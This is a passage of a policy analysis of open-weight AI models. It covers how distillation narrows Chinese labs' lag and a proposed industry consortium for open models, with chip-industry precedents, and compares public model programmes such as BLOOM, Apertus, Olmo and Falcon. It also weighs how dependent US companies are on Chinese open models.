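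Kyle Chan, who testified to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party in April, wanted the distillation campaigns stopped but said that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. He pointed to original methods in Chinese papers that American researchers recognise as real advances. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox*, an investor's essay, also credits Chinese laboratories with strong researchers and pre-trained models. The highest number comes from a War on the Rocks commentary, which says distillation gave DeepSeek and Moonshot a "nearly 90 percent operational discount". That phrase could refer to their prices or their training costs.

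Savings from distillation can be converted into months of lag behind the leading developer. The leader's costs rise 2.5-fold a year and the computing needed for a fixed capability falls sixfold, so each year of lag cuts a follower's costs fifteenfold relative to the leader's current spending. If distillation halves a developer's costs, losing access to it would put the developer about three months further behind on the same budget. If distillation saves 90%, the added lag would be about ten months. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen. Without distillation, the average would be between ten and seventeen months, depending on which saving is right. The lower end seems likelier, because distillation helps mainly with post-training and does not reduce the cost of pre-training.

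Western open developers would also be affected to some extent. According to Sequoia's essay, they may lawfully train on the outputs of Chinese open models, as Thinking Machines did when its Inkling model learned from Kimi. If Kimi fell behind, developers who train on its outputs would have a weaker model to learn from.

Companies that sell answers to the public probably cannot stop distillation completely, because they cannot easily tell which customers will train on those answers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google pool what they learn about suspicious use through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023, according to a Bloomberg report that Fudan's account relays. The security agencies advise companies to alter their answers slightly when they suspect distillation, to make the data less useful, but this risks giving worse answers to honest customers who ask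 many questions. A partial block is more plausible, and it would add weeks or a few months to the lag.

### Lambert's case for a consortium

Developers that trail the leader still have to fund their training. Epoch AI estimated in October that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, so each of the six earns on average about a thirtieth as much as one of the two American firms. A firm that spent a thirtieth as much on training as the leader would trail by about fifteen months. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, which takes about a fifth of the leader's current spending. Investors pay most of the difference, and some state support and probably some distillation make up the rest.

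Lambert doubts that this can last. He explains why in Interconnects' *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, written after he talked to Percy Liang, who heads Marin, a Stanford project that trains fully open models. He expects plenty of small open models but fewer and fewer fully open ones near the frontier, because the best models are becoming more profitable to sell. He also expects Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai to show financial strain in the coming years if they keep publishing their best work. Businesses that rely on open models would then try to secure their supply, and since few could afford a training run alone, they would share one. He calls a consortium of companies "the only long-term stable path" to well-funded models near the frontier.

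Events since Lambert wrote have not followed this course. Reflection and Meta both released large open models in the autumn of 2026, and Moonshot's valuation rose to $50 billion. He did say the change would take years.

He treats Nvidia as the best-placed sponsor for now, and he gives three ways in which it might withdraw:

- **Nemotron succeeds too well.** Nvidia pulls back to avoid competing with its largest customers. This could happen without any announcement, because Nvidia would only have to make the next Nemotron smaller or release it later. An outsider might not be able to tell.
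- **Chip profits shrink.** Lambert imagines a 2031 in which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are rich enough to design all their own chips, which would leave Nvidia without the spare cash for free models. Customers already have alternatives. Anthropic's prospectus says that it runs on Amazon's and Google's chips and AMD's as well as Nvidia's. But with Nvidia's sales doubling in a year, this is a danger for the next decade.
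- **Nvidia decides to compete.** If its models became good enough, Nvidia might keep its chips to build a superintelligent system of its own and never release the weights. This looks the least likely of the three, since Nvidia would be fighting the customers who supply nearly all its income while depriving them of chips.

Two of the three would follow from Nvidia's success.

### What each member would pay

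Lambert thinks many companies would pay a tenth of the cost of a frontier model, or a fiftieth if the consortium grew large enough. If a frontier run costs $1 billion now and the cost grows 2.5-fold a year, a run in three years would cost $15.6 billion, or about $310 million for each of fifty members. At Epoch AI's more recent growth rate of 3.5-fold a year, it would cost $43 billion, or nearly $860 million each.

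Few companies would pay that much for a model they could download free. But a consortium does not have to match the leader, and the follower's discount greatly reduces its costs. The table assumes that costs grow 2.5-fold and the computing needed falls sixfold each year.

| Position after three years | Cost of the run | Each of 10 members | Each of 50 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level with the leader | $15.6 billion | $1.56 billion | $310 million |
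| Six months behind | $4.0 billion | $400 million | $81 million |
| A year behind | $1.0 billion | $104 million | $21 million |

A consortium of fifty members could build a model a year behind the frontier if each member paid about what Arcee spent on Trinity Large. Experiments and staff might double or triple the total, but a large bank or car maker could still afford its share. Nobody would want the model while Moonshot or Meta was giving away a better one, so a consortium on this scale makes sense as a replacement for today's sponsors after they leave.

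### Why members might not join, or might not agree

Free riding would be as tempting for companies as for the states that might share a CERN for AI. A company has a reason to join only if it thinks the project would collapse without it, which is seldom true with fifty members. Lambert answers that members would influence the design, such as the size of the model, and would get early access to prepare their own tools. But early access works against the project's purpose. If members had the model three months before everyone else, a model six months behind the frontier would be nine months behind when the public got it.

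Charging hosts would be a better way to reduce free riding. A levy of five cents per million tokens would raise about $730 million a year from the 40 trillion tokens a day that Fireworks alone handles. No single model would get all that traffic, but other hosts' traffic would add to the total. A voluntary levy would fail, because hosts that refused to pay could undercut those that did. A licence like Moonshot's would solve this.

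Members would also disagree about what to build. A cloud company would want a very large model that few customers could run themselves, and a manufacturer would want one that fits on a machine in its factory. Lambert admits that his instinct is that the idea will fail, because training a good model takes a team that focuses on one vision and does not try to please everybody.

At the rates used above, getting three months closer to the frontier takes about twice the money. If a committee took an extra three months to settle the design, it would set the programme back about as much as losing half its budget.

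A reader who commented on Lambert's post predicted that rival laboratories would contribute to the shared model but keep the important improvements to themselves. This would be a serious problem for a consortium of model developers and a smaller one for a consortium of users such as banks, which have no secret training methods to hide. However, a consortium of users would have to hire its own research team and compete for staff with companies that pay far more.

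Antitrust law is probably the smallest obstacle. The laboratories want a safe harbour for cooperating on security, but American law has treated joint research leniently since the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984. Under the act, courts weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harm to competition. A venture that notifies the government in advance pays only actual damages if it loses, rather than the usual triple damages. A project that published its results for everyone, including competitors, would be easy to defend. The risk would rise if members agreed to stop training their own models.

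### Two consortia from the chip industry

American chip makers tried both kinds of cooperation in the late 1980s, when Japanese companies were taking their markets. In 1987 fourteen of them founded Sematech, with about $100 million a year from the Pentagon and a similar amount from the members. They planned to develop manufacturing methods together but were reluctant to share their best techniques, so Sematech turned to the companies that made the industry's machines, which every member bought and none competed to sell. Micron and LSI Logic had left by the early 1990s, but Sematech lasted for decades, and members kept paying after federal money ended in 1996, which suggests they found it useful. American firms regained the lead in world chip sales during the early 1990s, though economists dispute how much Sematech contributed. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that Sematech led members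 to cut their own research by about $300 million a year, so the shared programme partly replaced work they would have done anyway.

In 1989, seven companies, including IBM and Intel, announced US Memories, a venture to make memory chips. They wanted to raise about $1 billion for a plant that would free American computer makers from Japanese suppliers. There had been a shortage of chips the year before, and buyers had complained about prices. By the time the founders asked for money, the shortage had eased, and computer makers such as Apple and Compaq declined to invest. The project collapsed in January 1990.

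An open-model consortium would resemble Sematech if it paid for things every member needs and none sells, such as training data, tests and perhaps a base model for each member to finish in its own way. Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition already divides the work roughly like this, except that one company pays for most of it. A consortium formed to guarantee a complete near-frontier model would be closer to US Memories. Companies would have to pay for an assured supply of models while Chinese developers were still giving away better ones. Computer makers turned down much the same deal in 1989. Buyers will probably consider the idea seriously only after the free releases stop, when the last open models are already ageing.

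## What public programmes have built so far

Since 2022, public bodies in Europe, Asia, the Gulf and the United States have supported open models with grants, supercomputer time, subsidised chips and, in the United Arab Emirates, state-funded laboratories. Researchers rely on some of the resulting models, but businesses have mostly chosen commercial ones. Since 2023, no public programme is known to have released a model that matches the best open-weight models from companies.

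### BLOOM and its successors

The first large attempt was BLOOM, a model with 176 billion weights. More than a thousand researchers in BigScience, a project that Hugging Face organised, trained it in 2022 on Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The computing time was worth about €3 million. BLOOM covered 46 human languages, and BigScience published the weights, the code and part of the data.

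BLOOM was as large as OpenAI's GPT-3 but did worse on English tests. One reason was that BigScience trained it on too little text for its size, about 350 billion tokens, or two for every weight. In March 2022, the month training began, researchers at DeepMind reported that the best use of a given amount of computing is to train a smaller model on more text, with roughly 20 tokens per weight. Meta had made the same mistake with OPT-175B, the closest commercial equivalent. But Meta could try again, and in February 2023 it released a Llama model with 13 billion weights that beat GPT-3 on most tests. BigScience was a one-off project and had no budget for a second run.

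The table sets the main model of each later programme beside a leading open-weight model that a company had released by then.

| Programme | Public support | Main model | What its makers published | Standing at release | Commercial open model of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (France) | Supercomputer time worth about €3 million | 176 billion weights, July 2022 | Weights, code, part of the data | Below GPT-3 in English | Meta's OPT-175B, for approved researchers |
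| Falcon (UAE) | State laboratory; cost undisclosed | 180 billion, September 2023 | Weights, part of the data | Top of Hugging Face's leaderboard | Llama 2, 70 billion |
| Apertus (Switzerland) | Time on a public supercomputer | 70 billion, September 2025 | Everything | Competitive for its size, by the project's account | DeepSeek-V3.1, 671 billion |
| Olmo (United States) | $75 million from the government and $77 million from Nvidia, over five years | Olmo 3, 32 billion, November 2025 | Everything | Strong for a fully open model, well behind the leaders | Kimi K2 Thinking, 1 trillion |
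| K2 (UAE) | State-funded university | K2-V2, 70 billion, December 2025 | Everything | Among the strongest fully open models | DeepSeek-V3.2, 671 billion |
| Sovereign model contest (South Korea) | About 530 billion won planned ($380 million) | K-EXAONE, 236 billion, and A.X K1, 519 billion, around New Year 2026 | Weights | K-EXAONE about ten index points behind the leaders | DeepSeek-V3.2, 671 billion |
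| IndiaAI Mission (India) | 4,096 chips for six months to the start-up Sarvam | Sarvam 105B, March 2026 | Weights | Good in Indian languages, well behind overall | GLM-5, 744 billion |
| OpenEuroLLM (EU) | €20.6 million of a €37.4 million budget | Small test models only, by early 2026 | Everything, when finished | None yet | None to compare |

The entries for South Korea, India, the Emirates and the EU stop at spring 2026, and newer models may have followed. All the models in the table are now well behind Kimi K3.

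### What Apertus lacked

Apertus is the most revealing case because its developers had plenty of computing power. Switzerland's two federal institutes of technology, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). According to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, the launch of the centre's Alps supercomputer, which has 11,000 Nvidia GH200 chips, prompted the project. The team wanted to test whether a public machine could handle work on this scale and to show that developers could build large models while respecting data rights.

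CSCS granted the project time on Alps, according to the technical report, *Apertus* (2025). The cost can be estimated from the size of the run. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections to the weights. Apertus has 70 billion weights and its developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, which comes to about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At 40% of a chip's peak speed, the run would take 4.4 million chip-hours, or $9 million to $18 million at $2 to $4 per chip-hour.

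Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, both among the best open models, used slightly less computing than Switzerland's, but Switzerland's model is much weaker.

Some of the difference comes from design. DeepSeek and Moonshot use only part of the model for each token, which gets more capability from the same number of operations, while Apertus uses all its weights every time. The Swiss team also used about 40% of its training data for languages other than English, which helps little on most public tests. Post-training probably mattered more than either. Apertus could not reason step by step at launch, eight months after DeepSeek had published R1. Apertus 1.5, released in July 2026, added reasoning, images and audio, and accepts four times as much text at once, according to DCOD's *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

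DCOD reports that the canton of Ticino runs an internal translation service on Apertus for sensitive government documents, and that Bajour, a news site in Basel, uses the model to draft a daily newsletter and search the cantonal parliament's debates. More than ten companies host Apertus, including the telephone company Swisscom. *Swiss AI model Apertus one year on* (Ibrahim, 2026) counted over four million downloads in the first year but found that weaknesses on key tasks still limited the model's competitiveness.

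Apertus's yearly total of four million downloads is small beside those of the commercial families. Lambert and Brand count 153.6 million downloads of Alibaba's Qwen models in February 2026 alone, so Qwen matches that in less than a day. Automated systems inflate both counts, and Qwen comes in dozens of sizes, many small enough for any laptop, but correcting for this would not bring the totals close. Europe's share of the new models that developers build on existing ones fell from 58% in January 2024 to 4% in February 2026.

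### Machines built for other work

A shared supercomputer suits scientists who each need a few processors for some hours. Training a large model uses thousands of chips together for weeks, and all of them have to finish each step before any can start the next, so one broken chip or slow cable holds up the whole run. If each chip fails once in five years, a group of 4,096 has a failure about every eleven hours. Engineers therefore save the state of the run often, which for a model with 70 billion weights means writing roughly 840 gigabytes each time.

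*An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), written by staff of CSCS, EPFL, ETH Zurich, Nvidia and the computer maker HPE, describes storage that could not keep up and links between chips that had to be stabilised before the run could go ahead. BigScience prepared for hardware failures by training BLOOM on 384 of its 416 chips in a new section of Jean Zay and keeping the other 32 as spares.

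This obstacle shrinks with experience, because the work engineers had to do to turn Alps from a scientific machine into a platform for machine learning will also serve their next models. Apertus 2.0 is already training on thousands of the same chips and should appear in early 2027, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*. Imanol Schlag, who leads the project with Martin Jaggi, said it would be the largest model the project could train on its own machines, with a focus on programming, mathematics and agents.

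Experiments are harder to fit onto a shared machine than the final run. *Open by design* (2026), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the maker of Olmo, estimates that exploratory work can take up 82% of the effort of training a model. If that held for a model like Apertus, the experiments behind it would cost $40 million to $80 million on top of the final run. A committee that allocates time on a national supercomputer can defend one famous training run more easily than four times as much computing for attempts that mostly fail.

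### Staff, and the money that keeps them

Ai2 has lost staff who could earn far more elsewhere. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. GeekWire, a Seattle news site, found that by mid-May at least ten former Ai2 staff had joined Microsoft's superintelligence team, including the core of the group that built Olmo. Nathan Lambert, who worked on Olmo's post-training, left separately. In *Farewell Ai2*, published in Interconnects, he wrote that he had nearly taken an industry job, and blamed a system in which scientists cannot easily get support for work in the public interest.

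Ten people left, about 5% of Ai2's staff, and Ai2 called this a small number of departures. But few people know how to run a large training effort from start to finish, and Ai2 lost several of them at once. A new government-backed cluster had come online a week before GeekWire's report.

Pay was only part of the reason. Ai2's main backer is the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that the late Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen planned. People familiar with the situation told GeekWire that the fund was replacing its yearly budget for Ai2 with funding by proposal, and that it was likely to favour practical uses of AI over building open models. The fund said Ai2's work and mission remained the same. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, had already said when Farhadi left that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit", and that the board had to weigh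 whether charitable money was best spent trying to keep pace.

Ai2 has since published training software for large models and, on 30 November, Olmicro, a set of five small models for research. Its announcements from August to November 2026 include no general-purpose successor to Olmo 3. Ai2 retains some of the expertise. Noah Smith, who leads the government-funded project, stayed, and Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, came back.

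### Lawful data

A public body that publishes its training data must be able to defend every part of it. Apertus's developers left out websites whose owners had told AI companies not to crawl them, removed personal information and used a training method that discourages the model from memorising passages, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* page. They applied owners' current wishes even to pages collected years earlier, before most owners knew to object.

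In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues at EPFL and ETH Zurich trained small models with and without data from sites that had opted out. Excluding those sites hardly affected the models' general knowledge but weakened them in specialised fields, above all medicine, where a few large publishers hold much of the best text. The models were far smaller than Apertus, and the effect may grow as more owners opt out. Using only lawful data therefore explains at most a little of Apertus's weakness, and in return a hospital or ministry gets a model whose sources it can check.

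Public laboratories are also short of data that they could legally use. Companies with popular products learn from millions of conversations which answers people like and where the model fails. Since September 2026, Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, has offered Apertus 1.5 in its assistant, Lumo. Users can agree to share their conversations, which go to the researchers in anonymous form, according to Blick. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) also presents the feedback as a way to improve the model. People who choose a privacy company's assistant may be less willing than most to share what they type.

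### Slow starts, wide remits and fixed budgets

The US National Science Foundation and Nvidia announced their award to Ai2 on 14 August 2025, and the cluster it pays for began work in May 2026. Moonshot released at least two new Kimi models in those nine months. India's government approved the money for its AI programme in March 2024 and chose Sarvam to build a national model in April 2025. Sarvam published the weights of its large model in March 2026. South Korea moved much faster, naming its contestants in August 2025 and getting their first models by the end of December.

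Most programmes also have several goals. The American grant goes towards a suite of models for science, and NSF lists finding new materials, predicting what proteins do and training a workforce among its purposes. Four universities share in the work. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025, aims to cover all the EU's official languages and several others. It divides its budget among about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, which gives each roughly €600,000 a year, enough for a few researchers. Europe's public supercomputers provide its computing time separately, so the project can train more than its budget suggests, but its staff are still spread thinly.

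A fixed budget is worth less every year in a field where costs keep rising. The American award comes to $30 million a year. If Ai2 spent all of it on chips at $4 an hour each, it could rent about 870 of them around the clock, a twelfth of the number Reflection used for one stage of training Beam. A developer with a constant budget falls about four months further behind the best closed models each year, so Ai2 would lose well over a year over the five-year grant even if it spent the money perfectly.

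### What researchers do with a fully open model

These models look much better as research tools. Ai2 releases Olmo's data and code, along with copies of the model saved during training. Scientists can use these to study why the model behaves as it does, and can change one thing and retrain it to test an explanation.

Yuan He, then at the University of Oxford, and his colleagues used Olmo's public training data to study why models sometimes recognise a fact stated one way but miss it when the statement is reversed. They counted how often each person or place appeared in the data and found that models do better when the statement starts with the more common name. Nobody outside Alibaba could run that test on Qwen. Ai2 reported in November that other teams had used its releases to trace where a model's reasoning ability came from, find gaps in its medical knowledge and measure how much text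 it reuses from books.

Safety research depends on the same access. A note under Lambert's post on consortia in Interconnects lists interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, as one of the heaviest uses of Olmo. Olmicro is meant for such work. Its five models, from 275 million to 2.7 billion weights, share one design and training recipe, so researchers can see at what size or stage of training an ability appears. They can also restart training from a saved copy with a different recipe.

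Findings about Olmo may not hold for Claude or Kimi K3, because a small model may lack the abilities that worry people in large ones, such as carrying out a cyberattack over many hours. Lambert adds that public recipes for post-training are about as far behind those of the leading companies as they have ever been, and are falling further behind. Scientists can therefore learn more from the 2025 recipe about how models learn than about how companies now train their agents.

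Published methods can also reach leading developers. In 2024 Ai2's Tülu 3 project set out to beat Meta's post-training of Llama 3, starting from Meta's own base model. The paper named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer. DeepSeek's R1 made the approach famous a few months later. DeepSeek may well have developed the method independently, but Tülu 3 published it first, without paying for pre-training.

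Public programmes are also strong in languages that companies neglect. Apertus was trained on more than a thousand languages, and its developers thanked Lia Rumantscha, an organisation that promotes Romansh. Only about 60,000 people speak Romansh, too few for any company to earn much from serving them. Sarvam's models cover India's 22 officially recognised languages, some of which have tens of millions of speakers, a market that foreign developers have been slow to serve.

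Public projects also train people. Several of the engineers who built BLOOM later joined Mistral, which within a year or so was publishing some of the best open models in the world. The people who left Ai2 went to Microsoft. France and the United States keep these skills, but a programme that counts trained engineers among its results has to accept that many will end up building closed models.

### Whether this justifies the money

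Swiss or American taxpayers could ask why their government should train a model when better ones are free. For several of the uses above, that is a good objection. Ticino could keep its documents on its own machines by running a Mistral or Qwen model there. A country that wants a model to speak its language well can usually adapt an existing one for far less than it would cost to train a new one, and publish the text it collected so that other developers can improve their next models too.

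Research on the training process is different because it depends on published training data, which adapting Qwen does not provide. Companies rarely publish this data. Nvidia comes closest with Nemotron, so public laboratories now fill a smaller gap than they did in 2024. But Nvidia has no commercial reason to save and publish models from every stage of training for research.

The American government pays Ai2 about $15 million a year, a tiny fraction of what one near-frontier developer spends. Ai2 argues that this money achieves more because other laboratories can learn from its failed experiments as well as reuse its models. It has an interest in saying so, and lessons about training go out of date quickly. But the graduate students who build on Ai2's Olmo models would otherwise have to do without them or do the expensive part of the work themselves. On that evidence, the grant looks well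 worth its cost as support for science.

The argument for Apertus rests more on insurance against losing access to other countries' models. Schlag told a conference in Zurich that access to foreign AI was not guaranteed, and Blick recalled the American order in June that took away Anthropic's models. Apertus 1.5 would be a poor replacement for Claude, but Switzerland has paid for a team that has trained one large model and is training another. A government that takes this view should judge the programme more by whether the team stays together and improves than by the number of downloads.

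### Contests, state laboratories, subsidised chips and grants

South Korea's contest has produced the largest models of any public programme. In August 2025 the science ministry chose five teams, led by LG, SK Telecom, Naver, NC AI (a subsidiary of a games company) and the start-up Upstage. It offered them chips and data, and planned to eliminate teams every six months or so until two remained. The goal was to reach 95% of the performance of the leading foreign models. LG reported that its model, K-EXAONE, scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index, which put it seventh among open-weight models. The best Chinese open-weight models scored about 42 at the time.

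The contest was quick mainly because the contestants already had experience building models. LG had been publishing EXAONE models before it began, and would probably have trained another without the prize. In January 2026 the ministry eliminated Naver, one of the most experienced contestants, because it had used part of a Chinese Qwen model to process images and the contest required teams to train everything themselves. A government that wanted the best model, rather than independence from China, would have had less reason to eliminate Naver. The ministry also eliminated NC AI in the same round, then let in a new team, Motif Technologies.

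Falcon, from the Emirates, is the only public model here that has led the field. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, released it in May 2023 with 40 billion weights, and it topped Hugging Face's leaderboard. Falcon 180B followed in September and narrowly beat Llama 2. Its licence required companies and individuals to get permission before selling access to the model, almost three years before Moonshot attached a similar condition to K3. The institute then turned to smaller models, and the largest in its Falcon-H1 series of May 2025 has 34 billion weights. A state laboratory needs no customers and can act fast, but it can also change direction without explaining why, and outsiders never learned what Falcon cost.

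The Emirates' other effort took longer to become independent. In September 2025, the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence released K2 Think, a reasoning model built on Alibaba's Qwen and unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. K2 Think's successor, released in January 2026, is built on the university's own K2-V2, whose training data and method are public.

India's government supplies chips. It provided the start-up Sarvam with 4,096 Nvidia H100s for six months, which would have cost about $36 million at $2 per chip-hour. Sarvam used them to train models with 30 billion and 105 billion weights from scratch, and released the models under Apache 2.0. Its earlier model, adapted from one of Mistral's, drew a few hundred downloads in its first two days and a good deal of mockery. With the government's chips, Sarvam went from that to a respectable model in about a year, which is probably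 the best result per dollar in the table.

Grants to researchers, as for Olmo, Apertus and OpenEuroLLM, have produced smaller models more slowly, but with everything published. South Korea and India got bigger models faster from companies, but mostly got only the weights. This difference is unsurprising, since a company that has to sell services afterwards has reasons to keep its data private, while a university laboratory earns its reputation by publishing.

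A government could pay for both by giving chips to companies that can already train a large model and requiring the data and recipe in return. None of the programmes in the table has done so on a large scale, though some US proposals come close. Companies would want more money for giving up more. The record also gives governments reason to promise a strong team several rounds of support. The BLOOM project ended after one model, Ai2 lost its core group when its funding became uncertain, and the Swiss will be able to use most of what they learned on Alps only in Apertus 2.0. That model, due in the first quarter of 2027, will be the best test so far of how much a public laboratory gains from a second attempt on the same machine.

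## Whether it matters whose open models the world builds on

Many businesses that want a free model choose a Chinese one, and few choose one from a public programme. The strategic case for a national programme assumes that choosing Chinese models will later hurt these businesses or their country. How much it would hurt them depends mainly on how hard the models would be to replace and whether their weights contain anything harmful.

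### What the adoption figures count

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, April 2026, revised May 2026) is the most detailed public count of downloads, covering about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face. By March 2026 users had downloaded Chinese models 1.15 billion times, American models 723 million times and European models 163 million times. Chinese models made up about 62% of downloads in the year to March. The House committees that investigated American use of Chinese models give a lower figure, 41% of a year's downloads, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). The figures probably differ because Lambert and Brand leave out image generators and several other kinds of model.

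Each request for a model's files counts as a download. An automated test that fetches a small model every hour adds 24 downloads a day, while a company that copies a model to its own servers once and uses it for years adds one. Models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of all downloads. Download counts are therefore a better guide to what developers try out than to how much the models are used.

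Lambert and Brand also count derivatives, the models that developers make by adapting an existing one. Of the new derivatives that appeared on Hugging Face in February 2026, 70% started from Chinese models, nearly all of them Alibaba's Qwen, up from 10% in November 2023. The count depends on developers uploading their versions and naming the original, so it omits models that companies keep private.

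The marketplace OpenRouter comes closer to measuring how much work models do, because it counts tokens. In January 2026 Chinese models handled 72.7% of the tokens going to the ten most popular open models, up from 2.8% fourteen months earlier. According to Uren, 60% of American token requests on OpenRouter in August 2026 went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. So Chinese models must have handled at least 30% of all American requests there.

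The committees warn that such data could "drastically understate" Chinese models' reach, because a company that runs a model on its own machines sends nothing through OpenRouter and pays the developer nothing. The data are also biased the other way, because OpenAI and Anthropic sell most of their tokens directly to customers, and those sales don't appear on OpenRouter. People who use a marketplace are also more likely than most to shop around for a cheap model. In December 2025 the venture firm Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated from a survey that Chinese open models handled only about 1% of the language-model use that enterprises bought through APIs, the interfaces that let one program call another.

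| Measure | Chinese share | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Language-model downloads, year to March 2026 | About 62% | How much anyone uses the model afterwards |
| New derivatives, February 2026 | 70% | Versions that companies keep private |
| OpenRouter tokens for the top ten open models, January 2026 | 72.7% | Closed models, private servers and direct sales |
| OpenRouter requests from the United States, August 2026 | Over 30% | Private servers and direct sales |
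| Enterprise API use, 2025 survey | About 1% | Private servers, and all growth since |

Chinese models clearly lead among people who have chosen open weights. Their share of all AI use in the United States is much smaller. Nobody knows the exact figure, though it has probably grown a good deal since Menlo's survey.

Developers do not seem to choose models by nationality. Lambert and Brand divide each model's downloads by those of the tenth most popular model of similar size at the same age, so a score above 1 means the model is in the top ten. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 half a year after its release and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super scored 19 after two weeks, while DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1. The two American models had weaker competition because the best-known Chinese models are larger. But developers evidently adopt an American model quickly when it is the size they need.

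### Three American companies

The committees studied three companies in detail. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) and Bot Mutiny describe what each runs.

| Company | What it runs | Paid to Chinese developers | How fast it could switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customised Qwen models on American servers: an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and a tool that summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day | Nothing | No public estimate |
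| DoorDash | 25 Chinese model families, each with at least $5,000 of running costs | Nothing | Up to six months for one model, almost at once for most others |
| Anysphere (Cursor) | Composer 2, a coding model built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | No public figure | Exploring a phase-out, with no timetable |

All three said they choose models for performance, cost, speed and flexibility. Airbnb told the committees that closed models offered "limited flexibility". Its engineers Gibson and Elmalaha give an example of the value of flexibility in *Frontier quality at 1% of the cost*. They describe a tool that checks content for breaches of Airbnb's policy on prices and payments before publication, and has to answer within 200 milliseconds. They fine-tuned a model with about 2 billion effective weights and compared it with frontier models on 10,000 test examples. It matched their quality in under 100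 milliseconds at about 1% of the cost. The model's size label, E2B, is one that Google uses for Gemma, so the base model was probably American.

DoorDash's 25 families don't necessarily mean heavy use, because the threshold is only $5,000 each. Together they need only have cost $125,000, about the price of renting three or four chips for a year, though the true sum could be far higher. DoorDash's co-founder Tony Xu has said the company sends some tasks to Kimi through an internal system, according to Stocktwits' *Trump Administration Reportedly Weighs 'Name And Shame' Plan*. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists customer assistance, coding and taking inventory among the three companies' uses.

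Anysphere depends most on its Chinese model, because it sells Composer 2 under its own name. Moonshot said in March 2026 that Cursor used Kimi through the host Fireworks under an authorised commercial partnership. *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anysphere cited "geopolitical risk" when it told the committees it might phase out the model. Anysphere also has a commercial motive. Its owner, SpaceX, develops the Grok models, and Cursor has helped to train them, Mint reports. SpaceX would presumably prefer Cursor to be built on Grok rather than a competitor's model, regardless of US-China relations.

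These are three large technology companies with skilled engineers, and the committees call them illustrative. A small firm that bought a chatbot from a supplier might not know which model the chatbot uses.

### Huawei's equipment and downloaded weights

The chairmen of the two committees fear another "rip and replace" effort like the $5 billion programme to remove Huawei and ZTE equipment from American phone networks. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner also cite DJI, the Chinese drone maker. American police forces, farmers and power companies had widely adopted its drones before the government restricted new foreign drone models in December 2025.

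A company that holds Qwen's weights needs nothing more from Alibaba, and Beijing cannot take them back. A phone company that bought Huawei equipment, by contrast, needed Huawei for spare parts and software updates, and engineers had to visit every mast to remove the equipment.

DoorDash's estimate allows a rough cost comparison. If its hardest replacement took ten engineers six months, at $300,000 a year each, it would cost $1.5 million. American companies would have to carry out more than 3,000 projects of that size to spend as much as the Huawei programme. That many is conceivable across the whole economy, but DoorDash, a heavy user, reported only one. The companies would also pay for the work themselves, whereas Congress paid to replace the phone equipment because small rural carriers could not.

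OpenRouter's history also suggests that users of unmodified models switch readily. Lambert and Brand report that Meta's share of open-model tokens there fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. DeepSeek's share fell from 75.6% in June 2025 to 31.1% the following January. By then, Xiaomi's new model had risen from zero to 27.2% in about a month.

However, most of the users who left DeepSeek moved to other Chinese models. Leaving one company is easy, but how easily users can leave a country's models depends on how good the alternatives elsewhere are. Bot Mutiny reports that the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones, in the latest independent ranking that the committees reviewed. A user forced off Chinese models in 2026 could move to Muse Spark Open or Beam but would lose some quality, mostly in coding. If neither had existed, the user would have had to accept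 an older open model or pay for a closed one.

Paying for a closed model would matter much more to some companies than to others. Airbnb's assistant handles 80,000 exchanges a day. If each uses 10,000 tokens, the total is 292 billion tokens a year, which costs $146,000 at 50 cents per million. At 30 times that price, the widest gap the committees found between American and Chinese models, the cost is $4.4 million, which is trivial for a company with annual revenue of more than $11 billion. For Cursor, which mainly sells model output, even a tripling of token prices could wipe out its profit.

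Switching models is hardest for companies that have trained theirs further. Developers often fine-tune by making an adapter, a small file of changes to a model's weights. An adapter fits only the model it was made for, so a company that changes models has to train all its adapters again. Companies that still have their training data and tests can mostly rerun the process, and Airbnb has an in-house tool for doing so. The cost rises with the amount of extra training. Lee Robinson of Cursor said in March that only about a quarter of the computing used for Composer 2 went into the Kimi base. Anysphere, which makes Cursor, would have to repeat most of the remaining three quarters if it changed to a new base model.

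Hidden derivatives cause a different problem, because a buyer cannot plan to replace a model it does not know it is using. The public learned that Composer 2 was built on Kimi only when an outside developer identified the base, though Cursor's technical report does name it. A model's origins can also be mixed. DeepSeek has published a model made by training Meta's Llama on answers from its own R1, and users have downloaded it 4.6 million times. Lambert and Brand count it as Chinese because they classify models by where the releasing organisation has its headquarters.

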